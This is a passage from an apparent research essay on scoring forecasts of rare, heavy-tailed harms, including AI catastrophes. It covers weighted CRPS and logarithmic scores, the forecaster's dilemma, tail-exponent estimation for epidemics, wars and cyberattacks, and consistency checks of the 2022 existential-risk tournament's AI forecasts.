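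Averaging the quantile score over all levels gives the CRPS (Holzmann and Klar, 2016, *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*). A forecaster who supplies only a list of quantiles can therefore get an approximate CRPS. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases and deaths, approximated the CRPS this way with 23 quantiles per forecast.

The threshold-weighted CRPS is for people who care mainly about large harms:

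twCRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

The weight w(x) is usually 1 for sizes above the threshold and 0 below it. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalent procedure, which raises every value below the threshold to the threshold, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then computes the ordinary CRPS. The score rewards a forecaster for getting both the likelihood and the size of large harms right, and is unaffected by how they spread their probability among smaller harms.

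One could instead weight the upper quantiles of the forecast. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes this as generally less useful, because it emphasizes part of the forecast rather than particular outcomes. The top 5% of one person's forecast might begin at 60 deaths and the top 5% of another's at 60,000, so the two would be graded on different harms.

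### Deaths or factors of ten

The CRPS can be infinite for forecasts with very heavy tails. Waghmare and Ziegel define it for distributions with a finite mean, but a Pareto distribution has an infinite mean if its exponent is 1 or less. Neither A nor B has a finite mean. B's CRPS is infinite whatever happens, even in a year without attacks.

We could make the scores finite by ignoring sizes above 8 billion deaths, roughly the world's population. But then, in a year when the threshold isn't passed, the threshold-weighted CRPS is 0.5 for A and 96 for B. B scores far worse, even though B gave such a year a higher probability than A did. About 97% of B's penalty comes from sizes above 1 million deaths, to which B gave a total probability of only about 0.1%. The penalty is still large because the score adds up the squares of these small probabilities over billions of possible death tolls.

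Scoring the logarithm of the harm fixes this. Each factor of ten then counts equally, so the range from 100 to 1,000 deaths matters as much as the range from 100 million to 1 billion.

| Threshold-weighted CRPS | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold not passed, in deaths | 0.5 | 96 |
| Threshold not passed, in factors of ten | 0.0022 | 0.0003 |
| 500 deaths, in deaths | 427 | 534 |
| 500 deaths, in factors of ten | 0.92 | 0.97 |

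On the logarithmic scale B wins the quiet year and A wins the year of the attack, which agrees with the logarithmic score.

Bosse and colleagues tested this change on real forecasts from the European hub, covering seven models and 32 locations. On the natural scale, the places and weeks with the most cases dominated the average score. On the logarithmic scale, the score depended on relative error, so a forecast of 200 cases when there were 100 received about the same penalty as a forecast of 200,000 when there were 100,000. The ranking of the models on any single forecast stayed mostly the same, but their average rankings changed considerably. Missing the start of a wave worsened a model's score more on the logarithmic scale than on the natural scale, while missing the peak worsened it less.

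Scoring the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome is proper, but taking the logarithm of the finished score is not. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, taking the logarithm of the score favoured overconfident forecasters.

Zeros are another complication, because zero has no logarithm. Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count, which makes little difference to counts above about 5. Hegre and colleagues decided against this for conflict deaths. In their data, 87% of monthly country totals were zero, so the arbitrary choice of what to add would have affected most of the scores. They also wanted to reward models for forecasting values other than zero. Severity forecasts with a threshold mostly avoid the problem, because if everything up to 50 deaths counts as 50, no outcome is scored as zero.

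The natural scale is still right for some purposes. A government that wants to minimise total deaths may reasonably care a thousand times more about an error of a million deaths than about an error of a thousand. But its ranking of forecasters will then depend mostly on their forecasts of the largest harms, where there are the fewest outcomes.

Averaging scores over different questions produces the same imbalance. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, explain that the CRPS gives more weight to questions with more uncertain outcomes. In their example, what counts as heavy rain varies by place, and each place has built its drains accordingly, so forecasts should be equally accurate everywhere. They propose a rescaled version of the threshold-weighted CRPS that treats the places alike. *Probabilistic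 AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) more simply computes both the ordinary CRPS and a scaled one to check whether they rank the models the same way.

Most published forecasts of AI harm give only a few exceedance probabilities rather than a full distribution, but these are enough for a rough score. The earlier cyberattack forecast gave probabilities of 30%, 6% and 0.6% for losses above $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. If the largest attack costs $50 billion, the three Brier penalties are 0.49, 0.8836 and 0.000036. The penalties add up to 1.37, which is a crude version of the CRPS on a logarithmic scale because the thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

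The logarithmic score also works here. The forecaster gave a 5.4% probability to a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, so the score is −ln 0.054 = 2.919, of which 1.204 comes from the likelihood forecast and 1.715 from the severity forecast. The penalty can now be infinite only if a forecaster gives zero probability to a whole band.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People usually judge forecasters after a disaster. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts this way can make the best forecaster look worse than a bad one.

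The simulation had 10,000 outcomes. Each was the sum of a signal, which a good forecaster could know in advance, and noise, which nobody could predict. The ideal forecaster reported the signal. The "extremist" always added 2.5 to the signal, a gross exaggeration because the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. A third forecaster ignored the signal and always forecast the long-run average of zero.

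| Mean squared error | All outcomes | Largest 5% only |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal forecaster | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error is ten times the ideal forecaster's over all outcomes, but the extremist wins when only the largest 5% count.

This happens because extreme outcomes are usually due partly to noise. When the outcome is 2, the ideal forecast averages 0.67, because two-thirds of the outcome's variance is noise. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is slightly closer. The ideal forecaster hasn't made a mistake, because the noise was unpredictable. Most of the time the noise doesn't produce an extreme outcome, and the extremist's forecast is then far too high.

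The same problem arises when forecasters give a whole distribution. In the same simulation, the ideal forecaster's average logarithmic score over all outcomes was 1.22 and the extremist's was 5.90, where lower is better. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist again scored better, with 1.88 against the ideal forecaster's 2.30.

A forecaster could exploit this. Suppose a newspaper grades only forecasts for years in which more than 50 people died. Someone who copied A's severity forecast but gave the attack a 100% probability would have a likelihood score of zero and beat A by 2.30. In a year without an attack, that forecast would deserve an infinite penalty, but the newspaper wouldn't grade it. Lerch and colleagues show more generally that if a grader counts only outcomes above a threshold, forecasters do best by removing all the probability they had put below it.

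The dilemma is weaker when outcomes are easier to predict. As Lerch and colleagues reduced the noise in their simulation, the ideal forecaster eventually scored best on the extreme outcomes too. This is unlikely to help forecasters of AI catastrophes much, because nobody knows of a signal that reliably precedes one.

### Counting every case

The remedy is to score every forecast, including those for periods when nothing happened, with a rule that gives more weight to large harms but is still proper. When Lerch and colleagues used the threshold-weighted CRPS with the threshold at the boundary of the top 5%, the ideal forecaster scored 0.018, the long-run average 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The ranking was correct again because the rule penalised the extremist's false alarms.

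Zhang and colleagues compared AI weather models with a leading physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models underestimated the records, and the underestimate was larger when the previous record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that AI models can't extrapolate beyond their training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that a perfect forecast of the average would show the same pattern, for the reason Lerch and colleagues gave.

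They tested four newer AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes, using weather records broken in 2022. In forecasts of heat two days ahead, one of these systems, WeatherNext 2, beat the physics-based ensemble by 20.8% on the threshold-weighted CRPS over all cases. In the cases where a record was broken, its ordinary CRPS was 3.1% worse than the ensemble's. For records broken by a very wide margin, its threshold-weighted CRPS was 60.9% better over all cases, but its ordinary CRPS was 17.9% worse on the records, of which there were only 28.

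About 99% of WeatherNext 2's 20.8% advantage came from cases in which no record was set, and the physics-based ensemble predicted the most extreme heat records about eight times too often. Avoiding false alarms is a skill that a proper score should reward. But the total shows almost nothing about how well a system predicts the size of a record when one is set. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore report how much of each total comes from cases with a record and how much from cases without one.

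Cases without large harms can also mislead when such harms are very rare. Lerch and colleagues point out that if no outcome in the sample passes the threshold, the forecaster who gave less probability to large harms always gets the better weighted score. They drew samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared two wrong forecasts, one with a light tail and one halfway between that forecast and the true distribution. As they raised the threshold, the tests favored the better forecast less often and the light-tailed one more often.

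When two forecasters give a harm the same probability and it doesn't occur that year, the threshold-weighted CRPS gives a better score to the one who forecast the lighter tail. This is a further weakness, because a year without the harm is no evidence about its severity. Both forecasters get the same logarithmic score, which is a good reason to prefer that score for rare harms.

Lerch and colleagues doubt that weighted scores add much. When one of two forecasts is exactly right, theory implies that the unweighted logarithmic score is close to the best way to identify it. Holzmann and Klar answer that weighted scores serve a different purpose. Someone worried about large harms should prefer a forecaster who is good on large harms and poor on small ones to one with the opposite record, but an unweighted score can rank the second forecaster higher. Their argument seems the stronger one for AI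 harms, because small incidents are far more common and would determine most of an unweighted score.

### Void unless the harm occurs

Grading severity only after a disaster is legitimate provided that the forecaster answered a separate question in advance: if an attack kills more than 50 people, how many will it kill? This method is easy to confuse with what the newspaper did. The grader scores the forecaster's conditional distribution if an attack passes the threshold, and voids the answer otherwise.

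With the logarithmic score, the newspaper grades f(y), the density in the overall forecast. A question that is void unless the threshold is passed is scored on f(y) / P(Y > t), the density given that the threshold has been passed. When the copycat raises A's probability of an attack from 10% to 100%, f(y) and P(Y > t) both become ten times larger, so their ratio doesn't change and the severity score stays at 8.52. Conditional questions can mislead people about causes, but scoring them this way doesn't reward forecasters for raising the probability of an attack.

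Holzmann and Klar prove that grading the conditional distribution is proper, but also that the score doesn't depend on how likely the forecaster said the event was. Someone with B's tail exponent would get a severity score of 8.11 whether they gave the attack a 90% chance or a one-in-a-million chance.

A conditional severity score therefore needs to be paired with a likelihood score that also counts quiet years. Holzmann and Klar show that adding any strictly proper score for the yes-or-no question closes the gap. A score is strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) gives the logarithmic and Brier scores as examples. With the logarithmic score, the sum is the score that A and B received at the start, which statisticians call the censored likelihood score. "Censored" means that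 for an outcome below the threshold, the score uses only the fact that it was below, not its exact size.

The choice of likelihood score can change the winner. After the attack that killed 500 people, the Brier penalty for likelihood is 0.81 for A and 0.96 for B. Adding the severity scores gives 9.33 for A and 9.07 for B, so B now wins overall. Both combinations are proper, but the Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, so it has less influence on the total when the severity score has no upper limit. Tournament organisers should choose the combination before forecasting begins, and publish the separate likelihood and severity scores alongside the total.

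They should also set the threshold in advance, because a threshold chosen after the event brings back the forecaster's dilemma. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues recommend that the people who will use the forecasts, not the forecasters, choose what to emphasise. A hospital regulator might set the threshold at 50 deaths and a pandemic agency at 100,000.

Even with all this settled, one disaster is weak evidence about which severity forecast is better. B's advantage of 0.41 means that B assigned a toll of 500 about 1.5 times the conditional density that A did. Someone who initially thought the two severity forecasts equally likely to be right should now favour B's by only 3 to 2.

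## Judging the extreme tail from few events

One attack barely separated A's severity forecast from B's. A longer record should help more, so forecasters use past pandemics, wars and cyberattacks to estimate the tail exponent α, which measures how quickly harms become rarer as they get larger.

### When the average is infinite

When α is 1, each tenfold range of harm sizes adds the same amount to the average harm, because harms in each range are ten times larger and ten times rarer than those in the range below. A Pareto distribution has no largest size, so the average is infinite. It is also infinite when α is below 1, because each range adds more than the one before. When α is above 1, each range adds less, and the average is αt/(α − 1), where t is the threshold. That is 3 times the threshold if α is 1.5 and 11 times if α is 1.1.

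Real harms have an upper limit, which makes the average finite. If an attack can't kill more than 8 billion people, attacks that kill more than 50 kill about 1,000 on average with A's exponent of 1, and about 40 million with B's exponent of 0.3. B's average is so high mostly because B's distribution gives such an attack a 1 in 290 chance of killing everyone on Earth. With a limit of 8 million deaths, A's average would fall to about 650 and B's to about 310,000. When α is well below 1, the average depends mainly on where the forecaster puts the limit.

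Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, explain why analysts still use infinite-mean models for losses that must be finite. These models often fit the data better, and if analysts add a bound or a lighter tail, their answers may depend on the bound they chose.

Averages of past events are also a poor guide. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law with today's average of 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. The average height in a sample of a few hundred people would probably be much too low.

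### Fitting a tail in four steps

The usual way to estimate a tail is the peaks-over-threshold method, which uses only the events above a high threshold u. It rests on a theorem of extreme value statistics. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which events exceed a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(Y > u + x, given Y > u) = (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and α = 1/ξ. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applied the method to 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19.

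The first step is to choose a threshold high enough for the approximation to be good but low enough to leave enough events. Cirillo and Taleb chose about 200,000 deaths, which left 25 epidemics. One of their tools was a plot of the average excess against the threshold, which should rise in a straight line once the threshold is high enough. Chen and Wang warn that this plot doesn't work when the mean is infinite, and Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the mean is infinite for epidemics.

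The second step is to find the values of ξ and β that make the observed excesses most probable. Cirillo and Taleb first transformed the death tolls so that a toll equal to the world's population, 7.7 billion, became infinite. This barely changes the tolls of recorded epidemics, because even the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths were far below the limit. They estimated ξ at 1.62 and β at about 1.17 million deaths, so α is about 0.62.

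The third step is to check that the estimate is stable. Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 copies of the data in which each death toll varied at random by up to 20%, and another 10,000 with up to seven epidemics missing. The estimates still implied an infinite mean. This suggests that the result is robust to errors in old chronicles, but it doesn't show how much the estimate depends on which epidemics happened to occur. The standard error of ξ, 0.52, measures that uncertainty and gives a 95% interval for α of about 0.4 to 1.7. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge in a footnote that more data could make the estimated mean finite.

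Finally, we extrapolate by multiplying the fitted probability by the share of events above the threshold. The fitted curve implies that 19% of epidemics above the threshold kill more than 10 million people, and 5 of the 25 in the record did. It also implies that 1.1% kill more than 1 billion, which no epidemic has done. If we move ξ by one standard error in either direction and hold β fixed, the 1.1% estimate ranges from 0.2% to 2.9%.

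Converting the curve back to the original scale also gives a finite average. For epidemics above the threshold, that average is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits all 72 epidemics well. Simulated log-normal data also reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. Corral found that α keeps rising as the threshold rises, as it would for log-normal data. A power law did as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics, those above about 350,000 deaths.

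The choice between these two models changes a forecast far less than the uncertainty in ξ does. Corral's log-normal implies that about 0.25% of epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths would kill more than 1 billion people, and Cirillo and Taleb's curve implies about 0.4%. Corral's mean is finite, but it is about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the average in the record.

### What ten events can show

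A simpler method, the Hill estimator, assumes that the tail above the threshold is exactly Pareto. With n events of sizes y₁ to yₙ above the threshold u, it is

α̂ = n ÷ [ln(y₁/u) + … + ln(yₙ/u)].

Events far above the threshold make the sum large and the estimated exponent small. The logarithms follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so the standard error of the estimate is about α/√n.

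If 10 events give an estimate of 1, the standard error is 0.32 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6, so we can't tell whether the mean is finite. This uncertainty affects extrapolation much more, as the last column shows.

| Events above the threshold | 95% interval when the estimate is 1 | Chance that an event is over 1,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 to 1.62 | 7% to 0.001% |
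| 25 | 0.61 to 1.39 | 1.5% to 0.007% |
| 100 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.4% to 0.03% |
| 400 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.2% to 0.05% |

These intervals assume that the threshold is right and the events are independent. Analysts usually choose the threshold by plotting the estimated exponent against the number of events used and looking for a flat stretch, but for some data the plot has none. Chen and Wang's example of the method working is the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, where roughly the largest 5% of fires give an exponent of about 0.85. Chen and Wang also cite a rule of thumb that the tail should be the top 1% to 5% of the data, so 10 usable events would require a record of 200 to 1,000 events.

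### Wars and cyberattacks

The record of wars is more informative than the record of epidemics. Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, of which 51 had at least 7,061 battle deaths. The published exponent of 1.53 is for the probability density. The exponent for the probability of exceeding a given size, α, is one lower, at 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07. The 95% interval of about 0.4 to 0.7 is entirely below 1, so if wars follow a power law, their average size is finite only because the population is.

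Clauset's model gives a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any 100 years. In simulations where nothing about war changed, 62% of histories had a stretch at least as quiet as 1940 to 2003, when only five wars in the deadliest quarter of the record began. Many people have taken that quiet as a sign that the world has become more peaceful, but it would have to last about another century to be good evidence of a change.

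Knowing what makes a harm grow helps in forecasting its severity. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied annual battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. From one year to the next, deaths sometimes rose 10-fold or even 100-fold, and they fell by the same factor about as often. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, which limited their total deaths, whereas wars between states remained at risk of escalating. Estimating the tail for one kind of war from data on the other would therefore give the wrong answer. The final size of a war already under way was still very hard to forecast.

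Cyberattacks are closer to the harms that AI forecasters worry about. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. A language model grouped the claims into four catastrophes and more than 150 small events that each hit at least two organisations. Each tenfold increase in size made an event 5 to 7 times less likely, so α is about 0.70 to 0.85. Henderson and colleagues expect an event 100 times the size of the largest in those years about once in 206 years, costing $100 billion to $250 billion.

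The dollar figure is the weakest part of that estimate. Claims show only insured losses, so Henderson and colleagues measured an event's size by the number of organisations that filed a claim, adjusted for the number of claims in their data from each year. All four catastrophes were among the ten largest events by this measure, but one ranked only seventh. Henderson and colleagues also assume that events with the same number of victims can differ tenfold in cost. The extrapolation further assumes that, since 2024, AI has not changed how far attacks spread.

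Earlier work on cyber losses also found very heavy tails. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports Hill estimates below 1 for losses between 2008 and 2020 and warns that such losses may be uninsurable. The last four rows of this table show estimates that Chen and Wang collected for several other harms.

| Harm | Events used | α |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in epidemics | 25 of 72 | 0.62 |
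| Battle deaths in wars between states | 51 of 95 | 0.53 |
| Organisations hit by a cyber event | More than 150 | 0.70 to 0.85 |
| Cyber losses, earlier studies | Varies | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Losses from nuclear accidents | Varies | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Banks' operational losses | Eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Losses from earthquakes | Varies | 0.6 to 1.5 |

A forecaster with no record of a particular AI harm could reasonably start from an exponent between 0.5 and 1.2. That range is still wide. With an exponent of 0.5, about 3% of harms above the threshold are more than 1,000 times the threshold, compared with about 0.025% at 1.2.

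### Taleb, Tetlock and yes-or-no questions

Philip Tetlock's tournaments showed that some people are consistently good at answering yes-or-no questions about world events. Nassim Taleb doubts that this skill carries over to heavy-tailed losses. In a 2013 paper, he and Tetlock distinguished yes-or-no bets from exposures in which the loss depends on the event's size, and warned that people confuse the two.

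Taleb developed the argument in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019). A yes-or-no question is scored the same whether an event barely passes the threshold or exceeds it a thousandfold. Suppose two forecasters both give a harm above the threshold a 10% chance, but the first believes that α is 1.5 and the second that it is 1.1. They will always score the same on that question, although the second expects losses almost four times as large. Taleb concludes that a good record on yes-or-no questions need not lead to good results when losses matter, and may even be a bad sign.

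Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail while its death toll has a very heavy one. Suppose the weekly growth rate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10%. After 20 weeks at that rate, the factor by which the epidemic has grown follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.5. Someone could estimate growth rates very well and still have no useful estimate of the average death toll.

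Pasquale Cirillo, in a section of *Forecasting* (2020), calls quantities with a tail exponent of 1 or less "trivially not predictable". To be cautious, Cirillo would also treat quantities with exponents up to 2.5 as unpredictable in practice, because the average of past events settles slowly. Taleb, Cirillo and Yaneer Bar-Yam criticised forecasting tournaments directly in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020).

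Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers replied in 2023 that the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, not to estimate the tails of losses. That purpose required questions that resolve quickly. They saw the two programmes as complementary, since Taleb wants warnings of systemic risk even if many are false alarms. They also asked how Taleb could justify expensive precautions without judging, at least tacitly, how probable the disaster is. They conceded that nobody knows how much their methods improve judgements about rare, high-impact events.

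Taleb's argument is right about averages but weaker for exceedance probabilities. If α is 0.5, the average is infinite, yet a harm above the threshold has a 10% chance of exceeding 100 times the threshold. Whether it does is a yes-or-no question. A forecaster who does well on questions with thresholds of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths has therefore shown some skill at predicting severity, up to the level of the largest events so far. The tournament record can't test skill beyond that level. Extreme value statistics, Taleb's preferred tool, extrapolates further, but from the same few events.

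### Different tails, almost the same score

More outcomes would help, but even then no proper scoring rule could reliably separate distributions with different tails, as Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. For any such rule and any true distribution, there are forecasts whose tails are too heavy but whose expected scores are arbitrarily close to the best possible score.

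The proof is short. Let G be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail. Mix them to get a forecast M that gives H a small weight ε:

M = (1 − ε)G + εH.

However small ε is, M has the tail exponent of H, because G's contribution becomes negligible at large enough sizes. Write S(F, G) for the expected penalty of forecast F when outcomes follow G. If outcomes followed M, a proper rule would give M an expected penalty no worse than G's, so S(M, M) ≤ S(G, M). Splitting both sides into outcomes from G and outcomes from H gives

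(1 − ε)S(M, G) + εS(M, H) ≤ (1 − ε)S(G, G) + εS(G, H).

Since the rule is proper, S(M, H) is at least S(H, H). Substituting this and rearranging gives

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [ε/(1 − ε)] × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

The left side is the extra penalty for forecasting M when G is true. The last bracket doesn't depend on ε, so the extra penalty shrinks to zero as ε does.

For the CRPS, which adds up squared errors over all thresholds, the extra penalty shrinks even faster. It equals the integral of (M − G)², and M − G is ε(H − G), so if the means are finite it is

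ε² ∫ (H(x) − G(x))² dx.

Suppose attacks above 50 deaths have a true exponent of 2, and a forecaster gives 99% weight to that exponent and 1% to an exponent of 1.25. The expected CRPS is 33.3 deaths for a perfect forecast, and this mixture raises it by only 0.0006. Yet the mixture makes an attack that kills more than 50,000 people almost 3 times as likely, and one that kills more than 50 million over 300 times as likely. Even with the logarithmic score, we would need more than 100,000 attacks above the threshold before we could expect the evidence against the mixture to reach 20 to 1.

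Scores can still help judge tails. If the forecaster had simply used an exponent of 1.25, about 32 attacks would be enough to reach the same odds. The theorem concerns forecasts that are nearly right where events are common and badly wrong where they are very rare.

Brehmer and Strokorb also show that no scoring rule can reward people for honestly reporting the exponent by itself. In the example, someone should report 2 if they are certain of G, but 1.25 if they give H any weight. Expected scores change gradually as that weight rises from zero, so no rule can make the best answer jump from 2 to 1.25. Asking for the probability of exceeding a particular size is better, and most users want the exponent in order to estimate that probability.

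Using several scoring rules together doesn't solve the problem either. Allen and colleagues prove that any set of rules that always detects a tail that is too heavy also gives unlimited penalties to forecasts whose tails are too light. We could use such a set to detect that two imperfect forecasters both had the wrong tail, but not to rank them.

### Checking occurrence and severity separately

Allen and colleagues propose using two ratios to check tail calibration, meaning whether large harms are as frequent and as severe as forecast.

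The occurrence ratio is the number of outcomes above the threshold divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of passing it. If a forecaster gave 200 separate questions a 5% chance each and 20 harms passed the threshold, the ratio is 20/10 = 2, and the forecaster's probabilities were half what they should have been.

The severity ratio uses only the outcomes above the threshold. For each one, we calculate the probability the forecaster gave to a harm of that size or smaller, given that the harm passed the threshold. For the attack that killed 500 people, this is 0.90 under A's forecast and 0.50 under B's. If the severity forecasts are right, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many attacks. For any u between 0 and 1, the severity ratio is the share of values at or below u, so it should be close to u. A forecaster whose values cluster near 1 keeps underestimating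 how bad large harms are.

Allen and colleagues set no minimum number of exceedances, but their confidence interval formulas can be used to estimate how many a useful check needs. With n exceedances, the standard error is roughly 1/√n for the occurrence ratio, if the true ratio is about 1, and 0.5/√n for the severity ratio at its midpoint.

| Exceedances | Occurrence ratio, 95% margin | Severity ratio at 0.5, 95% margin |
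|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.62 | ±0.31 |
| 100 | ±0.20 | ±0.10 |
| 400 | ±0.10 | ±0.05 |

About 100 exceedances are enough to find large errors, and about 400 are enough to find moderate ones. With 10, only a very large error would show up.

Allen and colleagues had far more than 10 when they tested forecasts of daily rainfall at 112 weather stations in central Europe. They had 81,548 forecasts, of which about 800 preceded rainfall above 10 mm and about 400 preceded rainfall above 15 mm. Two of the methods differed mainly in the shape of the distribution they assumed. The one with the lighter tail scored about 1% better on the CRPS, but it failed both tail checks decisively at these thresholds. The other method did much better, although it had a few marginal results and failed the severity check at 5 mm. Someone who looked only at the CRPS would have chosen the forecasts that were unreliable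 for heavy rain. (The tests treat every forecast as independent. Nearby stations often get rain from the same storm, so the effective number of exceedances was probably lower.)

Tail calibration is only a partial remedy. A forecaster who always issues the correct long-run distribution passes the check, even if they can't tell which years are dangerous. The check also can't detect errors far beyond the data. The forecast with 1% weight on the heavier tail would pass at a threshold of 50 deaths, because its severity ratio is never wrong by more than 0.002. The error would be clear in the occurrence ratio at 50,000 deaths, but only one attack in a million reaches that threshold.

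Making tail calibration the goal is also risky. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained models of British wind speeds with an extra penalty for poor tail calibration. In the simplest model, the penalty reduced the error in tail calibration by 65% but almost tripled the error in overall calibration. Adding a threshold-weighted CRPS to the training reduced the tail error by 45% and made overall calibration only 14% worse. Penalising errors in severity while ignoring occurrence made the forecasts much worse on every other measure.

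No record of catastrophic AI harms has 100 exceedances, or even 10. Lowering the threshold, for example from attacks that kill 50 people to attacks that injure anyone, would add more, but the tail may have a different shape above the lower threshold. In Corral's analysis of epidemics, a threshold of 33,000 deaths gave an exponent of 0.34, and higher thresholds gave higher exponents, which mean thinner tails. Extrapolating from the 33,000-death threshold would therefore have exaggerated the chance of the largest epidemics.

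## Checking published forecasts for consistency

Before any harm occurs, anyone can check whether a published set of forecasts is consistent, meaning that all its probabilities could be right at once. They can use the same arithmetic to work out the conditional severity that the forecasts imply, which is how severe a harm would be if it occurred, even if the forecasters never stated it.

### Sizes, dates and causes

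A larger harm can't be more likely than a smaller one, because any event that kills a million people also kills a thousand. A harm also can't be less likely to occur by 2050 than by 2030. Its total probability must be at least as high as its probability from the most likely cause, and no higher than the sum of its probabilities from all possible causes.

A forecaster's probabilities for separate scenarios should also combine to give their overall forecast. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance that various calamities would kill more than 1 million people in a single year within the next ten years. For AI, one forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 70% chance of a toll above 1 million if it arrived and 20% if it didn't. The overall probability should then be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%, which matches one of the group's six answers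 for AI.

Adding up the probabilities of different causes can overstate the total risk when the causes overlap. Samotsvety would count an AI-invented biological weapon used in a third world war three times, under AI, biological weapons and war. Its probabilities for all the calamities add up to about 98%, but the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 23%, the figure for war, to 98%.

### The 2022 tournament

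In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of global catastrophes. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar and the institute summarised the AI results and gave medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

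| Harm from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both groups pass the tests for size and date, but the test for causes gives a stranger result. For catastrophe by 2100, the superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, natural pathogens and other natural causes add up to 8.0%. When the institute asked separately about catastrophe from any cause, their median was 9.05%, which leaves about one percentage point for unlisted causes. For extinction, the medians for the listed causes add up to 0.47%, but the median for extinction from any cause is 1%, which leaves more than half the risk to unlisted causes.

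This doesn't prove that any superforecaster was inconsistent, because medians don't have to add up. Suppose three people each give a different cause a 1% chance of ending humanity and give the other two causes no chance. Each person's total is 1%, so the median total is 1%, but the median for every cause is zero. (The pathogen figures also come from a separate survey after the tournament, which not everyone answered.)

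### Likelihood or severity

Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives the implied chance of extinction if a catastrophe occurs.

| Implied chance of extinction given an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| Experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |

The experts' probability of extinction by 2100 is 7.9 times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is. The experts thought a catastrophe 5.6 times as likely, but extinction given a catastrophe only 1.4 times as likely. For extinction by 2050, the experts' probability is 37 times the superforecasters', and the groups also disagreed sharply about severity. The experts thought a catastrophe 6.8 times as likely and extinction given a catastrophe 5.4 times as likely.

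The disagreement about severity almost disappears after 2050. Between 2050 and 2100, the superforecasters' probability of catastrophe rises by 1.40 percentage points and their probability of extinction by 0.35, a ratio of 25%. The experts' probabilities rise by 7 and 1.9 points, a ratio of 27%. These ratios are approximate, partly because some extinctions after 2050 would follow catastrophes that began earlier. A plausible explanation is that the superforecasters doubted AI could kill everyone before 2050. One of the main arguments in the tournament was whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time.

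All of these are ratios of medians, which can differ greatly from the median of the forecasters' own ratios. Suppose three people give catastrophe probabilities of 1%, 10% and 20%, and extinction probabilities of 0.5%, 0.1% and 4%, respectively. The medians are 10% and 0.5%, so the implied chance of extinction given a catastrophe is 5%. But their own ratios are 50%, 1% and 20%, with a median of 20%.

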